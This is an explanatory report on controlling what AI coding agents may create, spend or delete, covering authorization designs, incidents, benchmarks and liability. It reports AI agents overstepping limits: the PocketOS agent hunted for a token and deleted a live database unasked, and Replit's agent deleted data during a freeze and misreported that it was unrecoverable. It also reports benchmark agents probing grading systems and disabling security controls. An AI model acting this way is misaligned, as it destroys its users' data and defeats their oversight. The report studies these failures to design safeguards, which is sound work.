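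Permissions are harder to manage when the agent passes part of the job to another agent. If the coding agent asks a database company's agent to design the tables, the second agent should get a narrower permission than the first, and the provider should be able to trace that permission back to the developer. South describes two ways to do this. The first agent can ask a central server for a narrower token, which makes revocation simpler but takes time. Or it can use a token format such as Macaroons, which lets anyone holding a token make a more restricted copy without contacting the server. This is faster, but there is no clear way to cancel all the copies at once. South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved and suggests tokens that work for a fixed number of operations, which limits the damage if revocation comes late. In the salon example, a token that allows the agent to create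 three resources would work well.

### Resources that come with their own permissions

South and colleagues prefer to limit agents by resource because resources are discrete and can be listed. This works less well for provisioning, since the new resource doesn't exist when the developer writes the list. The developer can permit "one server", but servers differ in what they are allowed to do.

A program on a rented server often needs to reach other services, so cloud providers let customers attach an identity to the server, and programs on the server can act with that identity's permissions. On AWS the identity is a role, a named set of permissions that a service or program can take on for a time. On Google Cloud it is a service account. Suppose the salon's agent may create servers but may not read the payroll files. If it creates a server whose role can read them, and it can run code on that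 server, it can read the payroll. The agent's effective authority has then grown beyond what the developer had in mind when she approved the server.

On AWS, permission to launch a server is not enough to give it a role. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* explains that the person or program making the request also needs permission to pass the role, and it lists further permissions for attaching, replacing and detaching one. An administrator's policy specifies which roles someone may pass. AWS tells administrators to make sure that nobody can pass a role with more permissions than they should have themselves, and advises against allowing "any role" in most cases. According to AWS's *IAM*, a guide to passing roles, the role's trust policy must also name the service that will use it. Google Cloud similarly requires whoever attaches a service account to a resource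 to have permission to act as that account.

For the salon's server, the administrator could let the agent pass one role that can reach only the appointments database. This closes the gap as long as she keeps the role narrow. But AWS says that most services need the role to be passed only once, during setup. If a colleague later gives the role access to the payroll files, the server gains that access too, without anyone making a new decision about the agent.

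These rules also apply only to identities attached to resources within one cloud. When an agent opens an account through Stripe's protocol, the permissions of its new credentials depend on the provider. An agent might also buy a service whose key can create more keys.

### Checking a resource before the agent can use it

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes one check for all of these cases. Its main example is a task with a budget of $20 for a single isolated server that can only read data. A check on the purchase would find nothing wrong with the price, order or delivery receipt, but the server arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

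They prove that checks of this kind can't be enough, because two purchases can have identical records but return resources with different powers. A monitor that checks only the records must treat both purchases the same way, so it either lets the dangerous resource through or blocks the harmless one. The resource itself therefore has to be examined after it arrives.

In their design, a trusted program called a broker stands between the agent and the provider. The process has six steps:

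1. The agent proposes the acquisition, and the broker checks it against the current approval.
2. The broker reserves any money or quota it needs.
3. The broker sends the request to the provider.
4. The broker quarantines whatever comes back, so the agent never sees the raw password or key.
5. A component called a resolver queries the provider to find out what the resource can really do.
6. The broker makes a second decision, about whether to activate the resource for the agent.

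The last decision depends mainly on two conditions. Somewhat simplified, they are:

$$\alpha_x \sqsubseteq F \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi_1(H') \wedge \dots \wedge \Phi_n(H')$$

In the first condition, $\alpha_x$ is what the new resource $x$ can do, and $F$ is the most that the approval allows this kind of acquisition to provide. The symbol between them means "no wider in any respect", including how long the resource lasts and whether the agent can pass its powers on. If the provider doesn't disclose something important, the resolver has to use a safe upper limit instead or leave the resource in quarantine.

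In the second condition, $H'$ is everything the agent would hold once it had the new resource, and each $\Phi$ is the safety rule attached to one current approval. Every rule must permit the whole collection, because resources that are harmless separately may not be harmless together. For example, a rule might let an agent hold a credential that reads customers' phone numbers or one that publishes to the web, but not both. The condition also catches an agent that signs up for four free servers under different names when its limit is one. A spending cap would not catch this because the servers cost nothing. Approvals with the same issuer, controller and policy version count together, so getting a second approval doesn't reset the limit.

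Each rule must be "downward closed", which means that if it permits a collection of resources, it must also permit any smaller or weaker one. Taking a resource away from the agent therefore can't break a safety rule. A requirement such as "the database must have a backup" can't be one of these rules, because deleting the backup would break it. Zhu and Wang check such requirements separately.

After activation, the agent gets only a reference to the resource. Each use goes through the broker, which issues a single-use permit and checks again at the moment of the action. If someone has widened the server's role since the broker issued the permit, the permit no longer works. A refund doesn't free up the agent's allowance, because it doesn't destroy the purchased credential.

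Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, but the proofs depend on eleven assumptions, several of which would be difficult to meet. Every acquisition and every later use has to go through the broker. The provider has to supply trustworthy evidence of what each resource can do, and the broker has to recognise when different names refer to the same customer or resource. The final check and the action must also happen as one indivisible step. A program that checks the permit and then makes an ordinary API call doesn't meet this requirement, so many existing services would need a special gateway in front of them.

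The first of these assumptions may be the biggest obstacle for coding agents. The versions Zhu and Wang tested exclude general command-line use and direct network access. To get the full guarantee, a developer would have to either force every command through the broker or stop the agent from using the command line, which was one of the two most reliable routes in Yang and colleagues' trial.

For their main test, Zhu and Wang wrote 60 scenarios covering five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. Their system accepted all 20 harmless scenarios and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separately written checker reached the same verdicts and rejected all 89 records that they had deliberately altered. They also tried six simplified checks that examined only the request or the purchase, and each accepted all 60 scenarios. As Zhu and Wang say,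 that last result isn't evidence about real payment or login systems, because they wrote the scenarios to pass those checks.

Another test used parts of two coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, with real containers (isolated software environments) on a local machine. Both harmless sequences finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. But the test didn't use a language model to choose the actions or involve a cloud provider. These tests suggest that the software follows its own rules. They didn't measure how often agents acquire excessive authority in practice, or show whether the broker would catch it at a real provider.

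A complete sequence of checks took a median of about 2 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to query a provider, which would probably be much longer.

Missing information seems a more serious problem than speed. Zhu and Wang searched 32 published descriptions, drawn from four agent and commerce protocols and one set of replication tests, for each of the 39 pieces of information their check needs. About 99 per cent of the time, the information was not available from the description. Much of this was expected, because a payment message does not need to describe a server's network access. Still, someone would have to build a resolver for each provider before the salon could use the system.

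The developer can apply the central idea without this machinery. She can have the agent create a server without starting it, check the role and network settings the server actually received, and start it only if they match what she approved. Zhu and Wang's container test follows the same order, with a second inspection just before the container starts.

### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

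Vendors have begun to sell identity systems for agents. In October 2025, South cited Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta, which sells login and access software. These products are meant to let a company discover, approve and audit its agents much as it does its staff. They resemble service accounts but are designed for agents that work across organisations. South found that the products worked poorly with one another and worried that an agent might eventually need dozens of identities. The products have probably changed since then, and a vendor's aims are weak evidence of how well its product separates an agent from its user.

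The argument for a new kind of identity is that older standards don't suit agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one client to one service. If OAuth is used unchanged, agents end up either reusing the person's own token or relying on keys with overly broad permissions. The review also found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain of delegation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards as a gap and notes that other controls depend on them.

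The point about consent is weaker than it sounds because, as South and colleagues observe, OAuth was designed to let access continue after the user goes offline. The developer has to be present when she grants permission, but not when the agent uses it. The difficulty comes when the agent needs permission for something she didn't foresee, but an existing standard lets it send a request to her phone and carry on with other work until she answers.

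Defenders of existing identities can also point out that an agent's request still comes from a program. A rule that forbids deleting the main database works equally well against an agent, a faulty script and an employee's mistake. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol for agents, reports that SPIFFE already runs in production at Uber, Stripe and Netflix, and rates SPIFFE's guarantees above its own for fixed programs inside one company's systems. The newer proposals are less finished. *AIP* reports that the authorization section of one draft standard for combining SPIFFE with OAuth reads "TODO Security."

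Some proponents want the identity to include the model and its version, so that a provider can judge how risky the agent is. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes standard fields for an agent's attributes and its chain of delegation. Identifying the model could help a provider block one with a known fault. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular agent may create a particular database, because the same model can work for a careful developer or a thief.

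Much of the disagreement depends on how many organisations are involved. South, who argues for better agent identities, accepts that existing standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and its tools and the user is present. An agency that runs its own coding agents in its own cloud account could get most of the benefit from separate program identities, narrow roles and a record of which employee started each task. The case for new standards is much stronger when one company's agent delegates work to another's and neither company can inspect the other's systems. The salon's app uses several providers but is closer to the single-organisation case, and it mainly needs a token that identifies both the developer and the agent. Even with a perfect agent identity, nobody could tell from it that the new server's role allowed it to read the payroll, so someone would still have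 to apply least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs) to the server as well as to the agent.

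## Limits on what an agent may create, spend or delete

The salon's developer can tell her agent never to delete the appointments database, or she can give it a credential that doesn't allow deletion. The language model receives the instruction as part of its input and usually follows it. The credential sets an enforced limit, because the provider's control plane checks it and refuses any request to delete the database. Instructions are still useful for rules that permission settings can't express, such as "ask me if you're unsure what this is for". But they give little protection when the agent has misunderstood what it is doing, which is when the developer most needs it.

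### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider, and used a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this account of Friday 24 April:

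1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that PocketOS used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
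4. It sent Railway a single request, "volumeDelete", with the token and the volume's ID. Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups stored with the volume went too.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and it quoted one of its rules against destructive commands. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. But Crane confirms that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and he concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

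Crane also wrote that he had no idea the token could delete a volume, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", or able to do anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that PocketOS had ended up with the broadest kind. The narrower tokens he describes mainly restrict where they work. A token for changing a live site's domains presumably has to work in the live environment, so PocketOS also needed a limit on what the token could do there.

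Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first told Crane that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that Railway had "evals", or tests of agent behaviour, for this. Railway runs such tests on its own agent, but the deletion request came from another company's agent, and the API treated it like a request from any script with a valid token.

News reports disagree about how much data PocketOS got back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post in which Crane says that Railway has recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News article, quotes him as saying that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in, which Cooper confirmed. These statements replace the account in Crane's first post, which he wrote while PocketOS was running on a three-month-old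 backup and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Techzine's report that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months' data matches that earlier account.

Abdelwahab of Railway says that the customer has "all their data". Crane did not say "all", so a small amount may still be missing. But Crane had already contacted lawyers and had no obvious reason to flatter Railway, so the reports of permanent loss are probably out of date.

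The recovery depended on copies that PocketOS could not access on its own. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's web dashboard, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used. Other customers can't count on a similar recovery. Eleven days earlier, someone had asked for help with another volume deleted through the API in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, and an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

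Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel them. After the PocketOS incident, it applied the same delay to deletions made through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

### Similar incidents at Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor trying out Replit's agent, reported that it had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him the data couldn't be recovered, but Replit's rollback feature restored it. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, lists the Replit failure among incidents with no attacker.

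Like the PocketOS agent, Replit's agent disobeyed an instruction and had enough access to do harm. But it used a database that the product had given it, while the PocketOS agent went looking for a token. Replit later separated development and production databases, which addresses its own incident more directly than the PocketOS one, because separation doesn't help much if an agent can find a credential for the production database.

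The third incident is disputed. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025 after deciding to delete and recreate part of a system. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It said no customers had contacted it about the problem. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

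These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Kiro may have chosen a destructive action that its role allowed. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, and any tool can indeed be given too broad a role. But an ordinary script deletes a system only if somebody wrote that step into it, whereas an agent can choose a deletion that nobody planned. An overly broad role is therefore probably more dangerous when an agent has it, although Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

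An AWS spokesperson also said, in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, and that users configure what it may do. So users can loosen this approval step, which makes it a weaker limit than a narrow role they cannot change.

### How often agents cause damage

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts 188 cases in which AI systems harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data security company that sells products for controlling AI agents and so benefits if the problem looks large.

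They gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including the 188.

Halamish and Tokarev define the 188 cases inconsistently, in one place as cases without an attacker and in another as cases that directly involved companies' live systems. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, and they don't explain the difference. They mention three separate incidents that each cost $47,000, so they may have counted the same incident more than once. They also repeat the claim that PocketOS permanently lost data, although Crane and Railway had reported its recovery a month earlier.

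Even a perfect count of incidents would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. Greater public interest in such stories could also have contributed. They argue that companies keep many incidents quiet, which seems plausible, especially for leaked passwords and excessive permissions. The collection is most useful for its examples. In one, a user reported that Claude Code had created a Google Cloud project, with billing set up, without the user's authorization. The cause was unclear.

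A controlled test can measure rates, but only for its own tasks. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 jobs, such as restoring power to a server, repairing a damaged database and setting up shared storage. It tested 18 combinations of coding tool and model three times on each job, and the environment was rebuilt before each attempt. The agents had full administrator rights and typically 30 minutes per job. They weren't shown the checks used to score them.

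The best combination of model and coding tool, Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code, scored 89.2 per cent on average, and the worst scored 45.5 per cent. These averages include credit for partly finished jobs. Fable 5 completed the job perfectly in 28 of its 36 attempts, or 78 per cent.

| Type of check | What it tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Whether the service worked again | 91.5% |
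| Durability | Whether the repair would survive a restart | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | Whether the agent had cleared up what was left over | 38.9% |

The cleanup figure comes from only two of the jobs. The leftovers included software packages, old settings and a marker for an incident that the agent should have closed. The figure is modest evidence that agents will also leave test databases behind. None of the jobs used a managed cloud service, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent that creates databases at a company like Neon.

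Gao and colleagues also used a language model to look for dangerous actions in logs containing 16,511 commands, and it flagged 27. In 22 of these, the agent was probing the test's grading system. Three destroyed files or data, including data the agent was supposed to be repairing, and two switched off a security system across several machines because one of its settings was in the way. Some logs were missing and the review was not exhaustive, so the real number may be higher.

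Some of the damage came from commands that looked harmless. With 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt opened a damaged database before saving its log of recent changes. Opening the database first can erase the data needed for the repair. A rule against deletion commands would not have prevented this.

### Rules checked before a request

Policy as code means writing rules in machine-readable form and having software check them before it carries out a request. Here is one rule for the booking app in plain pseudocode:

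```
For any request from the booking app's agent:

For example, a rule can allow an agent to create a branch in the "salon-booking" project if the environment is "test", fewer than 3 test branches are running, the new branch will expire within 7 days, and its owner label is "salon manager".

Otherwise REFUSE the request
```

Suppose the agent needs to test a new reminder feature. It requests a branch in the salon-booking project's test environment, labels it "salon manager" and sets it to expire in three days. One other test branch is running. The request meets all six conditions, so the software passes it to the control plane, which creates the branch.

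The next day the agent runs into a credential error and asks to delete the main database. The software refuses because the action is not "create branch", which makes the first condition false. The rule allows only the actions it lists, so it blocks deletion without mentioning it and also blocks actions that its author didn't think of.

Like Zhu and Wang's broker, this check works only on requests that go through it. If it runs inside the developer's coding tool, an agent that finds another token can send its request straight to the provider, as the PocketOS agent did. The check is harder to bypass if it runs in the provider's control plane or in a gateway that holds the only credential.

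A rule can also fail to block a request that destroys something. If it blocked only requests called "delete", it would allow a change from a "standard" to a "spot" Azure server, which destroys the old server. Tools such as Terraform can list the changes they are about to make, including any resource they will destroy and replace, and checking that list is safer than checking the request's name.

The booking app's rule also leaves some risks. A test branch may contain every customer's phone number, and the rule doesn't restrict what the agent does with them. If two requests for new branches arrive at once while two branches are running, the software might approve both and end up with four, unless it handles requests one at a time.

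Yang and colleagues propose checking an agent's whole plan instead of each request separately. The agent would first try different approaches in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. It would then write its chosen approach as a structured program, which software would check against formal policies before the agent changed anything in the live system. They also propose limiting the agent's privileges and rolling back changes that fail.

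The Azure trial gives a reason to check an agent's whole plan. Asked to change a server from "standard" to "spot", three of the four agents had to save an image of it, destroy it and build a new one from the image. All three failed while saving the image. An agent that continued after such a failure would destroy a server it could not rebuild. A check of the whole plan could require the save to succeed before the agent destroys the server.

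Yang and colleagues sketched this design but did not test it. Many organisations' policies exist only in ordinary language, so someone would have to translate them. The live system might also change between the rehearsal and the real run, for example if a colleague edited the same server through the web portal. Yang and colleagues suggest locks to prevent such clashes.

### Quotas and spending caps

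A quota limits how many resources an account can have, or how large they can be. The provider counts what already exists and refuses any request that would go over the limit. Quotas are simple and don't require anyone to judge what the agent is trying to do. A quota of 20 databases would have kept the web agency's runaway agent from reaching 400.

But a quota limits growth, so it would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. It could even lead to a deletion, if an agent reached its limit of branches and removed an old one to make room. If the agent can open several accounts, it may also get a new quota with each one.

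A spending cap limits the total cost, whereas a budget alert only sends a warning, which may arrive while everyone is asleep. Halamish and Tokarev mention a coding agent that kept retrying a failed operation and spent $4,200 in three hours, and another loop that made 2.3 million requests in a weekend. A cap would have limited the damage in both cases if the provider counted the charges quickly enough. If the provider adds up usage only once a day, an agent can spend far more than the cap before it is stopped.

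The agent's own running costs may need a separate cap, because a limit on the hosting bill would not cover them. In Gao and colleagues' test, the estimated cost of running one combination through all 12 jobs three times ranged from $0.82 to $193.93, and the most expensive combinations were not the most reliable. One attempt at a single job took 1,630 steps.

Someone also has to decide what happens when spending reaches the cap. Stopping a test server does little harm, but stopping the salon's live app on a Saturday morning might cost more than the overspending. A hard cap therefore makes sense for testing, and a warning with a higher cap makes sense for the live app. If the developer relies on Stripe's per-provider cap, she also has to track her total spending across providers. A spending cap would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because deleting a database costs little or nothing.

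### Test environments, delayed deletion and backups

A separate test environment gives the agent somewhere to make mistakes. In Latent Space's *Railway*, a podcast interview, Cooper describes letting users copy an environment along with its live data, test changes on the copy and merge them back once they work. Such a copy is more realistic than an outdated test system built by hand.

PocketOS had a test environment too, so having one is not enough. The developer also has to keep live credentials out of any files the agent can read. A test copy can also have effects outside the test. If the salon's test app still has the password for the text-message service, it may send real customers reminders about appointments that don't exist.

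Mistaken deletion requests will sometimes get through, and delaying the deletion gives customers time to cancel it. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab outlines how Railway does this. When a customer deletes a volume, the software schedules the deletion for a later time and keeps the data until then. Railway emails the customer a link to cancel the deletion.

As with expiry dates, the delay only helps if somebody notices in time. Crane found out almost immediately, but a salon that is closed on Sundays and Mondays could miss a 48-hour window that opened on a Saturday evening. A week-long window would suit the salon better, though it might have to pay for the extra storage.

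Delayed deletion can also confuse people and programs. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, on Railway's forum, meirelon complained that deletions weren't working after repeatedly requesting them. The volumes were still visible because they were in the 48-hour window before deletion. An agent could make the same mistake and then try something more drastic. Providers can reduce this risk by marking the resource as "scheduled for deletion" in their response to the agent.

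A more serious gap is that the delay usually applies to the volume, not its contents. An agent with the database password could erase every appointment and leave the volume in place but empty. Erasing records is data-plane work, so nothing unusual would show up in the control plane. To recover the appointments, the salon would need a backup from before the mistake.

That backup has to be somewhere the same credential can't reach. Crane complained that Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, so one request removed both. Even backups in several places can fail together if one provider controls them all. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a case, not involving an AI agent, in which Google Cloud mistakenly deleted a large Australian fund's systems. Google's copies in another region didn't prevent the loss, but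 the fund had a backup with a different company.

A nightly copy stored with a second provider would probably be enough for the salon, though the salon could still lose a day's bookings. Someone should occasionally restore a copy to check that it works. The coding agent should not have the password to the account with the second provider.

### Which actions should need approval

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself before any destructive action. He suggests typing the volume's name, or an approval by text message or email. Typing the name is a weak check because an agent can do it as easily as a person can, and email is weak if the agent can read the developer's inbox. A prompt on her phone is better, as long as it identifies the resource in words she will recognise. An ID such as "3d2c42fb" would not have told Crane much about what was being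 deleted.

The main objection to requiring approval is that it takes time and people stop reading the requests. Gao and colleagues' test logged about 32 commands per attempt. With 30 minutes for a typical job, a person approving each command would get about one request a minute. Cooper says agents need to know when to ask for help, because otherwise the system turns into an "interrupt factory". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, cites a survey by Rubrik of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, in which around 86 per cent said that overseeing agents manually took more effort than the agents saved. Rubrik is an AI security company, so its survey may overstate the problem.

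Some people respond by switching approvals off. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article claims that newer developers set their agents to confirm everything automatically. This is only one person's impression, but it is easy to see why a developer would do this after approving 30 harmless commands in a row. By then she is mostly approving out of habit, and is likely to approve the next command even if it deletes her database.

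Yang and colleagues propose letting agents handle routine work alone and involving a person when the stakes are high. They also want an agent to return control when it gets stuck, for example after repeated failures. At PocketOS, the agent was stuck on a credential that didn't match, and a question at that point would have cost somebody a minute. This seems a better use of people's attention than approving every command, since very few of the commands that Gao and colleagues examined looked destructive. For the salon, the division might look like this:

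| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Create a test branch | No approval, but a quota and an expiry date |
| Delete a test branch that the agent made | No approval |
| Buy a domain | Approval of the exact name and price |
| Publish a change that removes a column of live data | Approval, after a fresh backup |
| Delete the live database | Approval on the developer's phone, then a delay |
| Make customers' phone numbers public | Approval every time, because no backup can undo it |

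It is difficult to decide which actions are irreversible or costly, and the agent shouldn't do this by itself. By its own later account, the PocketOS agent assumed it was deleting something in staging, so it might have classed the action as routine. The provider is better placed to know that a volume holds a live database, but it can't tell how much the data matters to the customer. The developer therefore has to label important resources in advance, and an unlabelled resource should count as important.

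Costs also need a running total, because an agent could otherwise make 50 purchases of $9 each without reaching a $10 approval limit. The list of actions that need approval can get shorter as the other limits improve. For example, once the salon has a week's delay on deletions and a tested backup elsewhere, it can let the agent delete more without asking.

Grouping requests can reduce interruptions further. Railway's dashboard can collect several changes and show them in one list before applying them. The developer then makes one decision instead of several, though she may skim a long list and miss a deletion. It would help to put deletions at the top and ask about them separately. If she doesn't answer, the agent should leave the resources marked for deletion alone and continue with the rest of the job.

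## Accountability: contracts, liability and proposed rules

When these limits fail, asking who is accountable can mean asking who has to explain what happened, who has to repair the damage, or who has to pay for it. If an agent deletes the salon's appointments, the developer may be the only person who knows what she asked the agent to do, and the database provider may be the only company that can restore the data. Meanwhile, the salon loses its Saturday takings and may not be able to recover them from either the developer or the provider.

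### Four candidates for responsibility

The account holder is usually the first candidate for responsibility. She chose the agent, gave it a goal and a credential, and benefits if it works. She is also the only party likely to know which database holds real customer data and which holds made-up data. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq compares the PocketOS agent to an employee or contractor with too much access, and few people would excuse an employer who granted that access. The comparison is weaker when the account holder doesn't know the resource exists, or when nobody told her what her credential could do.

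The argument for holding the infrastructure provider responsible is that one fix by the provider protects all its customers, whichever agent they use. The provider designs the permissions, decides how fast a deletion takes effect and often holds the only surviving copy of the deleted data. But it can't see why a request was made, so a request to delete a live database looks the same whether or not the customer wants it deleted.

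An agent platform can see both the user's instruction and the agent's commands. It also picks the model, writes the standing instructions, decides which commands need approval and tells customers how safe the product is. In *Agentic AI Part II*, a survey of US law, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent was defectively designed if it lacked guardrails or did not require approval for high-stakes actions. If the user turned approvals off, the platform can cite that in its defense.

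Only the model developer can make the model less inclined to guess, and a fault in the model can appear in every product built on it. California made a related argument when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). That case concerns the developer's own conduct. It is harder to hold a developer responsible for a deletion in a customer's account, because other people chose the tools, credentials and backups.

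### Who was to blame at PocketOS

Crane blamed both of his vendors. He argued that PocketOS had followed vendors' recommendations by using a flagship model, writing explicit safety rules and choosing a product, Cursor, whose documentation described "Destructive Guardrails". He also cited a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". According to Crane, a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to prevent this. The advertising could matter as much as the deletion in a legal claim, because a customer who relied on a promised safeguard has a more specific complaint than one whose tool simply failed.

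Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, since they affected all its customers. He pointed out that Railway had promoted its connection for AI agents only the day before. Abdelwahab replied that Railway's API had carried out an authenticated request, as customers' scripts depend on it to do. He called the route the agent took a "legacy endpoint" and said that the newer connection provides short-lived tokens for projects the user selects. This answers some of Crane's complaint about the newer connection, but it does little about the old endpoint, which any agent that found a token could still use.

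Some social media users blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age reports that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." He has a point, but PocketOS had left the token in a file the agent could read.

Mondaq identifies four failures: a token with too many permissions, no confirmation before deletion, backups stored with the data, and no human approval for irreversible commands. It attributes the first three mainly to Railway's design and the last to how Cursor was set up. That seems fair, except that responsibility for the first was partly shared, since narrower tokens existed. Mondaq also wrongly calls the deletion request "unauthenticated". The request carried a valid token, and a provider has a much better defence if it acted on a request made with its customer's own token than if it acted on a stranger's request.

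Crane left the responsibility of Anthropic, the model's developer, for a later post. The three duties fall differently on the four companies:

| Company | What it could explain | What it could repair | The case for making it pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The task, its safety rules and why the token was in that file | Its customers' bookings, by hand | Its customers depended on its service |
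| Railway | Why a token made for domains could delete a volume | The deleted data | Its API allowed an instant deletion that the dashboard would have delayed |
| Cursor | Why its guardrails did not stop the command | The guardrails | PocketOS may have relied on its safety claims |
| Anthropic | How often the model breaks rules of this kind | The behaviour of later models | Weakest, as it controlled neither the token nor the API |

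Railway did the most important repair. The last column is much less certain. Neither Crane nor Railway mentions compensation in their posts. Crane's customers, who had not chosen any of these tools, spent their Saturday doing emergency manual work.

David Partida, a litigator, writes in Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law* that courts have so far consistently held the organisation that deploys an AI system responsible, although he calls the case law sparse. In this incident, PocketOS was both the deployer and the victim. The courts' approach could make PocketOS answerable to the car rental companies, but it wouldn't settle whether PocketOS could recover its losses from Railway or Cursor.

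### Who was to blame for the Kiro interruption

Amazon was the account holder, the cloud provider and the maker of the agent, so it could not blame another company. The dispute was over whether the tool or the engineer using it was at fault. Amazon called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Gizmodo replied that the agent had made the error, even though a person could have made the same one.

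The Financial Times reported a third possibility. According to The Decoder's summary, AWS treated the AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and the engineers involved didn't need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* quotes a senior employee who told the newspaper that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". If this is accurate, "user error" is true but incomplete, because one engineer may have had a badly configured role, but AWS had also allowed a change to go ahead without a second check.

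Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. According to The Decoder, this is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. But the change is weak evidence of fault, because a company can sensibly add a safeguard after an accident it could not have been expected to prevent. For a similar reason, US courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, though they may accept them as proof that a precaution was feasible. Railway's decision to delay deletions is also weak evidence of fault. If no customers complained, as Amazon says, there was probably little harm to compensate in its case, and the dispute was almost entirely about who owed an explanation.

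### How an agent's sign-up can bind a person

Suppose the salon's agent signs up for a paid database. US law had rules for purchases by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. That definition seems broad enough to include an AI agent.

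Section 14 covers the sign-up. In the version enacted by the Maine Legislature, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Here the agents are the provider's sign-up system and the salon's coding agent, so they can form a contract without the developer's knowledge. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can "probably" make binding transactions in this way.

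The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) removes the objection that no human was involved in a contract, but it doesn't always identify the other party. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, examines this question. UETA's introductory note states that electronic agents bind the people who use them. The federal E-SIGN Act adds the condition that the agent's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". New York, the only state without UETA, has its own electronic signature law, which doesn't mention electronic agents, so a court there might rely on E-SIGN.

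An official comment on section 14 says that the necessary intention comes from the "programming and use" of the machine. This works well for a business that programs its own ordering system, but the salon's developer uses an agent that other companies programmed, and their intentions may differ from hers. Proskauer imagines an AI tool whose maker has programmed it to buy from a preferred partner even when that is poor value for the user. A platform could in principle do the same with databases under Stripe's protocol, where the agent picks from a catalogue of providers. Proskauer doubts that such a mismatch would be enough to attribute the purchase to the programmer instead of the user, but a larger one might lead a court to examine the tool's terms more closely.

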